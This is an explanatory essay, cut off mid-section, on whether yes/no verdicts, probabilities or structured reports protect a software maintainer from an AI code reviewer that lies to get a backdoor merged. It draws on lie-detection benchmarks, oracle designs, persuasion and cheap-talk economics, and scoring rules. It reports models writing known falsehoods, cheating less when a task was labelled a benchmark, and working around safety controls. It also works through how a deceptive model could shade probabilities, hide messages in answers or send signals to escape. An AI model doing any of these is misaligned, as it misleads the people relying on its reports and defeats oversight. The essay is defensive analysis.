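# Yes/No Verdicts and Detailed Structured Reports from a Possibly Deceptive AI Model

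## Consulting a model that may want to mislead

People ask AI models about things they cannot settle alone, such as whether a contract contains harmful terms or whether a program is safe to install. The usual worry is that the model will make a mistake, but AI safety researchers also study the possibility that it could give the right answer but deliberately gives a false one to serve some aim. The person asking usually cannot redo the work, but can choose the form of the answer. A binary verdict is one of two options, such as yes or no, with nothing added. A structured report has several parts in a set form, which may be probabilities, a justification split into separate claims, or answers to many linked questions. More detail is not always safer, because it gives a deceptive model more material to persuade with as well as more claims to keep consistent.

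### One patch, four kinds of answer

A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared piece of software. Suppose a contributor she has never met sends her a 400-line patch that reworks a file server's login code. She fears it contains a backdoor (a hidden way in) but cannot tell from reading the code, so she asks a model that reads code far better than she does. The model may deliberately mislead her to get a backdoor through, perhaps because someone tampered with its training or because it picked up an aim there that nobody intended.

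Companies already sell products similar to this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a human to review.

Suppose the patch does contain a backdoor, a constant on line 212 that works as a master password, and the model knows this and wants the patch merged. The maintainer could ask for any of the following.

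- A yes or no. She asks whether the patch is free of backdoors, and the model answers yes.
- A probability. The model gives a 97% chance that the patch is clean. Her rule is to merge anything above 95%, so she merges it.
- A justification in numbered claims. (1) The patch changes three functions, all in the session module. (2) None of them opens a network connection. (3) The constant on line 212 is a test value that never reaches the released program. (4) Every successful login still passes the password check. Claims 1 and 2 are true, and claims 3 and 4 are false.
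- Answers to twenty linked questions. Question 4 is whether the constant on line 212 reaches the released program. Question 15 is whether deleting that constant would change how any login to the released program behaves. If the answer to question 4 is no, the answer to question 15 has to be no as well.

The model tells the same lie whether it answers with a bare yes or with numbered claims. The maintainer has nothing to check the yes against until somebody breaks into the server, but she can check the numbered claims by building the released program and looking for the constant.

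### Mistaken or deceptive

If she finds the backdoor a month later, she will know that the answer was false, but not whether the model lied or just missed the constant. The remedy depends on which happened, because a more capable model would probably miss fewer backdoors but would not necessarily hide fewer.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. This excludes models that are just incorrect, as well as reflexes. An opossum playing dead fools its predators without any view about what they think, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) likewise ties lying to belief, so a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying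 only if it still believes otherwise.

A test for lying therefore needs evidence of what the model believes as well as a record of what it said. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on exactly this comparison. Write *T* for the truth, *B* for the model's belief and *S* for its statement. The model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. It lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends the listener to accept *S*. For a patch that really does contain a backdoor, the combinations look like this:

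| The model believes | The model reports | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| backdoor | backdoor | yes | yes |
| backdoor | clean | yes | no |
| clean | clean | no | yes |
| clean | backdoor | no | no |

The last row looks odd, because the report is true. It is still dishonest, since the model asserted something it took to be false.

MASK measures *S* and *B* in separate conversations. One prompt pressures the model to state a falsehood, for instance by giving it an employer with something to hide. The researchers also use neutral prompts to ask the same factual question three times, adding two related questions for yes/no matters. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief, and if the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie. A second model translates each reply into a definite value, such as "was above 5%", and a program compares the values. This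 automatic pipeline matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. The benchmark covers only false statements, so a reviewer who described the patch accurately but left out line 212 would pass.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee greater honesty. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). Those models are old, and the trend has weakened. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 blog post, gives results for seven newer models. Most still fit the pattern, but two were much more honest than it predicts and also near the top for accuracy. Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of all but one earlier Claude model on a test of factual knowledge, yet on MASK it was less honest than other recent Claude models.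 When a system prompt steered it to write that the moon landing was faked, it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but wrote the text anyway because it judged the harm to be low.

The headline honesty score needs careful interpretation because it is one minus the share of lies. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard notes that evasive replies and missing beliefs, roughly 25–35% of cases, therefore count in a model's favour. A model that always told the maintainer "this patch deserves a careful look" would get a perfect score while being useless to her.

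Smith and colleagues object more basically that some of MASK's lies may be play-acting. One item asks the model to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its own posture, as if writing fiction. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise, which looks more like a changed belief than a lie.

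MASK's researchers can identify what a model believes because they supplied its motive to lie and can remove it by using a neutral prompt. The maintainer can't do this with a model that has its own reasons for wanting the backdoor merged, because it would still have that motive under a neutral prompt. Smith and colleagues concede that interrogation may be unreliable in this case.

What else could count as evidence of belief? Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence:

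1. The conversation itself contains the fact. If a tool has just reported that the constant ends up in the released program, and the model then denies it, the transcript is enough.
2. The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove the incentive to lie and change as little else as possible. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a close relative, "default belief": the stance that a model takes consistently, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie.
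3. The model's training required it to absorb the fact. A developer who deliberately trained a model to know about a certain backdoor has good grounds for saying that it knows.

Without such evidence, the text of an answer may not show whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having a certain hidden goal. One had been given the goal in training and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and only a detector that read the models' internal activity could tell them apart. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

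Even this kind of result depends on knowing beforehand which model is lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can expose some other way. When they surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to misbehave, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

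### Detection and containment

The maintainer can protect herself through detection and containment. Detection means finding out, from the report or from later events, that the model distorted the report. Containment means limiting the harm a distorted report can do, whether or not anyone notices the distortion. If she runs every new patch for a month on a test server with no customer data, she contains some of the damage without learning whether the model was honest. Discovering a lie after an attacker has copied the customer files is detection too, but it comes too late to limit the harm.

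A format can help detection but hurt containment, or the reverse. The numbered claims help detection because claim 3 is something she can look up. They may hurt containment because four confident sentences, two of them true, could persuade her to skip the second human reviewer she would otherwise have called. A bare yes gives her nothing to look up, but it makes containment easier. She can decide beforehand how to act on a yes, for example by putting the patch on the test server and nowhere else, and the answer can't include an argument for making an exception.

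Both effects appeared in one episode in November 2026, when a model's detailed explanations nearly got a correct warning dismissed but also supplied the proof that it was correct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks with tempting shortcuts and skimming the attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were convincing enough that the grader seemed to be at fault. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that their numbers were slightly different, and the differences changed what the program did.

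### A score as reward and as test

Once the truth about a patch is known, anyone can score the report on it. A yes or no verdict is either right or wrong. A probability can be scored with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a model the best expected score when it reports what it actually believes.

A developer can use the score as a reward. Training then makes high-scoring reports more likely, and the developer hopes it also makes the model a more honest reviewer. Scoring works on a model that is still being trained, or one that tries to score well for some other reason. It has no effect on a fully trained model that is trying to get the backdoor merged and is not trying to score well.

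An auditor can use the same score as a test, which works whether or not the model is trying to score well. Suppose the maintainer's records show 50 patches that the model rated 98% likely to be clean, and six of them turned out to contain a backdoor. If the model's probabilities were right, about one of the 50 should have contained a backdoor. If the patches are also independent, six or more would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries, so something is wrong with the reports.

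The cause remains uncertain, because an honest but overconfident model could leave the same record. The test also needs cases where the truth eventually emerged, and reports that the model gave under ordinary conditions. The second requirement is getting harder to meet. On one task built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. If an auditor uses only obvious tests, the model may behave better in them than when it reviews for the maintainer.

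### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the auditor turns the statistic into an alarm that flags suspicious reports. The true positive rate, *t*, is the share of deceptive reports that it flags, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the share of honest reports that it flags by mistake. Neither is what the maintainer wants to know when the alarm goes off. She wants the chance that this flagged report is deceptive, and that depends on the base rate, *b*, the share of all reports that are deceptive:

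chance that a flagged report is deceptive = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are deceptive, and an alarm catches 80% of the deceptive reports and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 80 deceptive reports and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 14% of the 575 flagged reports are deceptive.

Catching more lies barely raises the share of flagged reports that are deceptive. An alarm that caught all 100 would raise it only to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%. If a second alarm has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 72% of the reports that both flag are deceptive. The gain is smaller when both alarms make the same mistakes, as two tests of the same report often do.

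The same arithmetic applies to published detectors. Cooney and colleagues re-examined one whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%. If 1 report in 100 were deceptive, about 43% of its flags would be correct. Some kinds of misconduct are much rarer than 1 in 100. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. If deceptive patch reviews were that rare, fewer than 1 in 100 of the corrected detector's flags would be correct.

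A flag with a 14% chance of being right is still worth acting on if the action is cheap, such as paying a human expert to read line 212. It would be reckless to accuse the model of lying on that basis. In the first calculation, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged reports are deceptive, so the maintainer has reason to keep using her test server even when a report isn't flagged.

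## What a yes/no format limits and what it leaves open

A yes/no format keeps out arguments and any other content that could do harm by itself, such as a "corrected" patch with another backdoor in it.

### Oracles with a fixed list of answers

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Oracle paper*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, introduces two kinds that he and Xavier O'Rorke designed to stay safe even if the system is inclined to manipulate its users. One of them, the low-bandwidth oracle, resembles a yes/no format. The questioner first writes a finite list of answers, leaving out any she thinks would be dangerous to receive. The oracle picks one item from the list and has no other way to affect the world. She checks the answer, rewards the oracle if it was accurate, and shuts it down before asking anything else.

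An oracle limited to a fixed list of answers can't send the maintainer an argument, a threat or a piece of code, but it can still pick the wrong answer. Every answer on the list therefore has to be safe even when it is false. A list of "clean" and "backdoor" doesn't meet this requirement if she merges whatever the model calls clean. It more or less does if patches called clean go only to the test server.

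The model must also have no way to send information except by choosing an answer from the list. If it can choose how long to take, or can decline to answer, it can send more than two signals.

The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. A commenter on the post asked whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its goal, so they can in theory build it, and if necessary train it, to care about one episode at a time. That is a fair answer for a system whose designers actually chose its goal, but it doesn't help the maintainer, who fears that her model picked up an unintended aim in training. The list still protects her, because even a model with a hidden aim can't send a paragraph through a yes/no channel.

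The other design, the counterfactual oracle, may write answers of any length, so it depends entirely on the assumption about reward. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everyone, and the system scores it once the truth is known. The oracle can earn reward only in these cases. When people do read an answer, the episode has already ended. An oracle that maximizes only its score therefore answers as if nobody will ever read it, and gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Another commenter pointed out a possible gap in this design. An oracle might reason that if it writes a message meant to get oracles released, similar oracles have probably done so already, and one of them may be about to free it. Writing the message would then seem to raise its chances of being freed, even within a single episode.

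### How much fits through each format

A bit is the information in a choice between two options. A format with *k* possible answers can carry at most log₂ *k* bits.

| Format | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A whole-number percentage, 0 to 100 | 101 | about 6.7 bits |
| Twenty yes/no answers | about 1 million | 20 bits |
| A page of 3,000 characters | too many to list | roughly 3,000 bits |

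The figure for the page is an estimate. English is predictable enough that each extra character adds only about one bit.

Follow-up questions quickly restore the capacity that a yes/no format removes. If the maintainer asks whether the chance of a backdoor is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on, seven answers are enough to identify any whole-number percentage. Ten questions about each of 300 patches give the model 3,000 bits, as much as the page. The model could use them to pass a message to someone who reads the logs, such as the contributor who wrote the backdoor. Most of the answers would have to look sensible, so the model would probably hide its message in the close calls, where either answer is defensible. It would then need more questions to send the same message.

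Splitting a question between two oracles can still let a dangerous message through. Suppose an answer needs ten bits and each oracle supplies five. If the questioner can verify the first five before she starts the second oracle, the split is harmless. If she can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, predicting that the other will supply the rest. Low-bandwidth oracles therefore suit questions that break into small parts, each of which she can check before going on to the next.

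The amount of information an answer can carry is a poor guide to the damage it can do, though. One bit is enough in the maintainer's case, because the model's only goal is to get her to merge the patch.

### A persuader needs only two messages

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much a biased adviser can achieve with two possible answers when the listener knows about the bias. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation, so he can't lie about what he finds, but he can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

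If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions from an investigation with two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent", that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 30 + 30 = 60 get a "guilty" result. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this outcome.

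More detailed findings wouldn't help the prosecutor. Suppose an investigation had fifty possible outcomes and the judge would convict after twenty of them. Each of those twenty leaves her at least 50% sure of guilt, so she would also be at least 50% sure if she knew only that one of the twenty had occurred. The prosecutor can therefore report "convict" for those twenty and "acquit" for the other thirty, and get the same verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a persuader never needs more messages than the listener has actions. Restricting a persuader to yes or no therefore doesn't reduce its influence when the listener has only two options. If the maintainer can merge a patch, reject it or put it on the test server, a yes/no format may reduce the persuader's influence, but it would also stop an honest adviser from telling her which of the three was best.

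The same arithmetic applies to patches. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patches are clean and 100 contain a backdoor, and that the maintainer merges a patch only if she is more than 95% sure it is clean. Without advice she is 90% sure and merges nothing. A persuader that maximizes merges labels all 900 clean patches and 47 of the backdoored ones "clean". A patch with that label has a 900/947, or 95.04%, chance of being clean, so she merges all 947. If she demanded 99% certainty, only nine backdoors would get through. In this model, her standard of proof limits how many backdoors she merges, and the length of the answer has no effect.

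All 53 patches that the persuader calls bad have a backdoor. This is also a general result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a listener who takes the action the persuader likes least is certain that it is the right one. A maintainer who checked only the rejected patches would therefore find no mistakes, so she should spend her auditing time on the approved ones.

### Whether a trained model is committed

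The prosecutor's result depends on commitment, meaning that he fixes the investigation beforehand and can't alter what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow's other examples include a school that adopts a coarse grading policy and a rating agency that settles on a procedure for scoring hospitals.

Like the rating agency, a trained model has its reviewing habits set before the patches arrive, because its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while it reviews them. Anyone who tampered with the training therefore chose those habits in advance. If auditors sometimes find backdoors in patches the model approved, and developers penalise it for them during training, it may learn to let some backdoors through and report the rest, much as the optimal persuader does.

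Fixed weights are not enough, because "approve whatever I want merged" is also a fixed policy. The model must be prepared to reject patches that it would rather see merged, and the listener must know the model's policy. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation, but the maintainer can only estimate the model's habits from past cases, and a model that recognises tests can behave differently during them. Claude Fable 5.2 did something like this when it cheated far less on a task labelled as a benchmark.

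Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same listener. An AI model can therefore get at most 47 backdoors in 100 past the maintainer, provided that she understands how it reports. If she wrongly believes it is honest, it can say "clean" every time and get all 100 merged.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, nobody can check it, and the sender has made no commitment. A model that wants every patch merged and decides case by case will call every patch clean. A maintainer who understands this learns nothing from a "clean", stays at 90%, and merges nothing. Sobel explains in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) that such messages can convey information only if senders who know different things want different actions. Otherwise,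 they will all send whichever message works best. Sobel notes that this rules out informative cheap talk about quality.

Some information can get through when the two sides disagree only a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges contains the truth. Suppose the maintainer is gradually introducing new login code and must decide what share of her users to move to it. The best share for her is somewhere between 0 and 1. The model has access to this value, but she considers every value in that range equally likely. Her loss is the square of the distance between the share she picks and the best one. The model's loss is the square of the distance between her pick and a share that is higher than her best one by a fixed amount *b*, its bias.

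Exact reports can't be trusted even if the model's bias is only 0.05. If the decision-maker believed every report, the model would report 0.45 when the best share was 0.40. If she subtracted 0.05 from every report, the model would add another 0.05. Ranges can work because reporting the next range up would raise her choice further than even the model wants.

When she hears a range, her best choice is its midpoint. The model will report the correct range only if, when its information falls exactly on a boundary, it is indifferent between the midpoints on either side. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges of length *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 add up to 1 if *x* is 0.133. The model can therefore tell her that the best share is between 0 and 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or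 between 0.467 and 1, and she picks 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 respectively.

This holds at the 0.133 boundary, for example, because a model there does best when she picks 0.183. That is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so the two messages are equally good for it. Four ranges are impossible, because the extra lengths would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.25, even two ranges are impossible, because the second would have to be longer than the first by 1, which leaves no room for the first.

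*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates these limits as a rule. Under that rule, the maximum number of messages falls to three when the bias reaches 1/24 (about 0.042), to two at 1/12 (about 0.083), and to a single uninformative message at 1/4.

These limits hold whatever format she asks for. If she asked for a percentage, the model could use all 101 numbers, but they would convey at most three different meanings to her. A percentage can carry up to 6.7 bits, but this one would carry about 1.4 on average. A page of reasoning would be no more informative if she couldn't check any of it. Dean remarks that other labels, such as the names of football teams, would work just as well.

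A yes/no answer does nearly as well here as the best possible report. With two ranges, the boundary falls at 0.4. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.29 with no advice, 0.15 with two messages and 0.13 with three. If the bias is between 1/12 and 1/4, at most two messages can work.

Those maximums are for one message sent over a reliable channel. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that a longer conversation can improve the outcome for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35, so talking back and forth can still help at a bias of 0.25. Unreliable channels can help too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe Roger Myerson's example of a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in, but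 if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt can make the sender willing to be honest where a reliable message would have failed. In the same kind of model as the login example, Blume and colleagues find that a small amount of random error can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

Real language models may also reveal more than the theory predicts, since the theory assumes a sender that cares only about the outcome and has no reluctance to lie. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that casts language models as the adviser in this game, uses the maximum number of ranges as a reference point. A model that sorts the possible truths into many more groups than the maximum gives the receiver more information than any equilibrium of this kind allows. A model that uses fewer groups may still fit the theory, because less informative equilibria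 also exist. In one of them, called babbling, the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them.

### Where a short answer prevents exaggeration

In Crawford and Sobel's setting, a yes/no format leaves the listener slightly worse off or no worse off, but it can help her when she combines several respondents' answers. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, studies a decision-maker who wants to serve a whole group and therefore averages what its members seem to want. Suppose ten residents each tell a council how much to spend, on a scale from 0 to 1. A resident who wants 0.6 and says so can expect a decision of only about 0.51, because the other nine will average about 0.5. If the council took her literally, even a report of 1 would raise the result to only 0.55, so she reports 1. Other residents also exaggerate, upward or downward, so extreme answers stop meaning much.

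If the council asks a resident only whether spending should be above or below the middle of the scale, she can't exaggerate, and she answers honestly because doing so moves the decision towards what she wants. Kawamura shows that this two-message communication works for any number of respondents, and that in some settings the most informative communication possible gets closer to this two-message form as the group grows. A maintainer who averages risk ratings from ten AI reviewers, some more cautious than others, could also face exaggeration and could use the same kind of two-answer question to prevent it. The format works only against exaggeration. Kawamura's residents would have no conflict with the council if it were deciding for each of them alone, but a reviewer that wants a backdoor merged has a reason to give the wrong answer in any format.

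### Claims that the listener can verify

In cheap talk, longer answers have no advantage because nobody can check them. In Sanford Grossman's and Paul Milgrom's separate 1981 models, the sender can withhold information but can't state anything false. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe this as having to tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. Ruling out false statements can make the sender reveal everything it knows, even if it wants the same outcome whatever the truth is.

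Suppose now that the best share of users is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally likely, and that the model has worked out which it is but always tries to get a higher share chosen. It can attach test results, which the maintainer can rerun, proving that the code is safe up to some level. If it never attached any, she would choose the average, 50%. When the best share is 80%, the model gets a higher share by proving it. A missing proof then means 20%, 40% or 60%, which average 40%, so the model also gets a higher share by proving 60%. That leaves 20% and 40%, which average 30%, so the same applies at 40%. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only 20% left, so the maintainer can treat a missing proof as 20%.

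In Sobel's notes, unravelling depends on which kind of bound the sender can prove. It follows when the sender can prove that the truth is at least as high as some value. If the sender can instead prove that the truth is no higher than some value, no new equilibria arise, because a sender that wants a high share rarely gains by ruling out high values.

The maintainer also has to know what the model could have proved, and the proof has to be available whenever the claim is true. If a quarter of good patches come without test results for innocent reasons, the maintainer can no longer assume that missing results mean a bad patch, and a deceptive model can withhold the results for a bad patch without giving it away.

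The maintainer is also better off choosing the tests herself than letting the model choose them. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a persuader who chooses an investigation, sees the result in private and can withhold some of it, but whatever the persuader reports must be verifiable. If the listener knows which investigation was chosen, the possible outcomes are the same as in their original model, so the prosecutor still wins a conviction 60% of the time. Verification forces him to reveal what he found, but he still chooses what to investigate.

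A detailed report can include evidence, which a bare yes cannot, and this is the strongest reason so far to ask for one. Only the parts that the reader can check provide this advantage. The rest is still cheap talk, and it may persuade her anyway if she is less sceptical of explanations than the listeners in these models are.

### One question that defeats some liars

A single yes or no can be enough to learn the truth if the liar follows a rule. In an old puzzle, a traveller meets a guard who either always tells the truth or always lies, and she doesn't know which. She could ask, "If I asked you whether this patch is clean, would you say yes?" If the patch is clean, a truth-teller says yes. A liar would answer "Is this patch clean?" with no, but it lies about that too, so it also says yes. If the patch has a backdoor, both say no.

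This works because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Mossel and Schreiber (2025), in *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight*, ask what happens when the answer is a number, such as the questioner's weight. A liar can now give one wrong number to the direct question and a different wrong number when asked what it would have said, so the lies no longer cancel. They find three ways round this, each of which assumes something about the liar or about the answers it may give:

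- The liar always adds 10 kg. With two guards, one of each kind, she asks either of them what the other would say. A truth-teller accurately reports the liar's answer, which is 10 kg too high. A liar takes the truth-teller's correct answer and adds 10 kg. She subtracts 10 from whatever she hears.
- The liar picks at random and might give any number except the true one. She asks for an answer that the guard could give if asked her weight. Every wrong number is one that the liar could give, so naming one would be telling the truth. The only false reply left is her real weight. The method fails if there are some wrong numbers that the liar would never give.
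- The liar chooses its false answers in any way it likes. She asks what the guard would say in a world where it had to answer with either her true weight or her true weight plus 10 kg. This leaves one wrong answer again, and the lies cancel as in the original puzzle. It also requires guards that accept a list of options defined by the very fact she is trying to learn.

All of these liars can be identified because they have to lie. A respondent that answers every yes/no question wrongly is as informative as one that answers every question correctly, as long as the questioner knows which one she has. She may be able to learn this from a record of many verdicts.

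A strategic liar doesn't have to lie every time. Suppose the patch has a backdoor and the model is trying to get it merged. If a reviewer asks whether the patch is clean, the model falsely answers yes. If she instead asks whether it would answer yes to that question, it truthfully answers yes.

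## Probability reports and scoring rules

A strategic liar can evade a clever question, but it can't control what the maintainer later discovers. Once she learns which patches had backdoors, she can use one of the proper scoring rules that statisticians developed in the 1950s to score the probabilities the model reported.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose the model believes that a patch is clean with probability *p* and reports the probability *r*. Once the maintainer learns whether the patch is clean, she can score the report with either of two standard rules.

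- The Brier score is −(1 − *r*)² if the patch was clean and −*r*² if it had a backdoor. It runs from −1 to 0.
- The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the patch was clean and ln(1 − *r*) if it had a backdoor. It is never above 0 and has no lower limit.

A report of 97% on a backdoored patch gets a Brier score of −0.94 and a logarithmic score of −3.5.

Both are proper scoring rules, and the proofs are short. Under the Brier score, the model's expected loss is

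*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Under the logarithmic score, the model's expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its derivative with respect to *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above it, so the best report is again *p*.

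Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers already train language models on the logarithmic score, which they call cross-entropy loss. Computer scientists also use proper scores to pay for correct computations, in schemes called rational proofs.

### Small distortions are nearly free

The term (*r* − *p*)² is also the price of dishonesty. A model that shades its report by *d* loses only *d*² in expected Brier score. For a model that is 90% sure a patch is clean, the expected losses are:

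| Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.01 | infinite |

The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, but under both scores, a model that shades its reported probability slightly loses little expected score. This is true of any smooth proper score, because the expected score peaks at the honest report and a smooth curve is flat at its peak.

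If the maintainer merges patches rated at least 95% likely to be clean, and the model is 94% sure that one is clean, reporting 95% raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001. A report that is completely certain and completely wrong receives a penalty of 1. If the model is instead 99% sure that there is a backdoor and still reports 97% clean, its expected penalty rises by 0.92. A Brier score therefore deters large lies far better than small ones, but a small lie is enough to get a patch merged when the model's real estimate is just below the threshold.

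### Finding shading in the record

An auditor can look for shading by comparing ratings with outcomes, as before. Suppose the model rated a batch of patches 80% likely to be clean and the true rate is 70%. The number of resolved cases that the auditor needs is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the true rate and *d* is the shift. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real shift. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1, this comes to about 130 cases. For a shift of 0.02 it is about 3,200.

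The total loss is the number of cases times the loss from each shading, and it is the same in both examples because the *d*² cancels. By the time the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the shading, the model has lost about 1.3 Brier points, whether it shaded a lot or a little. Shading a little works better for a patient model, because it gets many more reports through before anyone notices.

These figures are reliable only if we eventually learn which patches were clean, and backdoors often go undiscovered. Suppose 90% of the patches in a batch are clean, but only half of the backdoors are ever found. Then 95% of the patches will be recorded as clean, and a model that gave each patch a 95% chance of being clean will look perfectly calibrated.

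The figures also hold only if the model distorts every report in the batch. If it shades by 0.1 on only one report in 50, the average shift is 0.002 and the auditor needs about 325,000 cases. A model with one backdoor to get through can be honest about everything else, and no realistic record of past scores would reveal the distortion. The auditor's best hope is to guess which kind of report the model distorts and check only those. If it distorts only reports on patches from new contributors, for example, 130 of those reports are enough.

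Finally, she should choose which cases to investigate without looking at the ratings. If she investigates mainly the patches that the model rated as risky, the model can avoid scrutiny by rating everything as safe. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar problem by having models choose from a menu of reports about which factors had shaped an answer. When the menu stated each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly hid factors if auditing was proportional to the report and told the truth if auditing did not depend on it. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. In a separate calculation of the best replies, auditing independent of the report made honesty optimal in every case, under both Brier and logarithmic scores. Making only 10% of audits independent of the report made honesty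 optimal in 98.4% of cases.

### A calibrated record can still mislead

Even with unlimited data, a calibration test can pass a model that hides what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives the example of a place where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster knows just as much but mixes the two kinds of day, announcing 60% for some and 40% for others. This forecaster also passes the test if it rains on 60% of the "60%" days and 40% of the "40%" days. A third forecaster, who announces only 100% and 0%, fails the test.

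Jain and Perchet prove that a well-informed forecaster can pass the test in the long run with any forecasts made by merging honest ones in this way. The test can therefore replace the commitment that the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* needed. If the penalty for failing is large enough, and the listener takes forecasts at face value as long as the forecaster keeps passing, the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals the prosecutor's.

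In the earlier example, a persuader got 47 backdoored patches merged by labelling them "clean" along with 900 patches that were clean. A model asked for probabilities can do the same by rating those 947 patches 95% likely to be clean and the remaining 53, which all have backdoors, 0%. About 95% of the patches rated 95% are clean, so the ratings are almost perfectly calibrated, but the 47 backdoored patches still get merged.

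The Brier score reflects the difference. A model that knew which patches had backdoors and said so would receive no penalty, while the merged ratings receive an average penalty of 0.045 per patch. But an honest reviewer with less skill could receive the same penalty, so the auditor has to know how well this model could have done, which she won't if the model is good at hiding its ability.

Passing a calibration test doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the process being forecast. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that someone with no such knowledge can still produce calibrated forecasts by adjusting them to the record so far. Jain and Perchet also defend calibration, showing that a listener who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well over time as she would have by always taking the best single action. If she instead learns from experience which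 actions have worked well, a common class of learning methods leaves her at least as exposed to a strategic forecaster, and sometimes more so.

### When the number decides what happens

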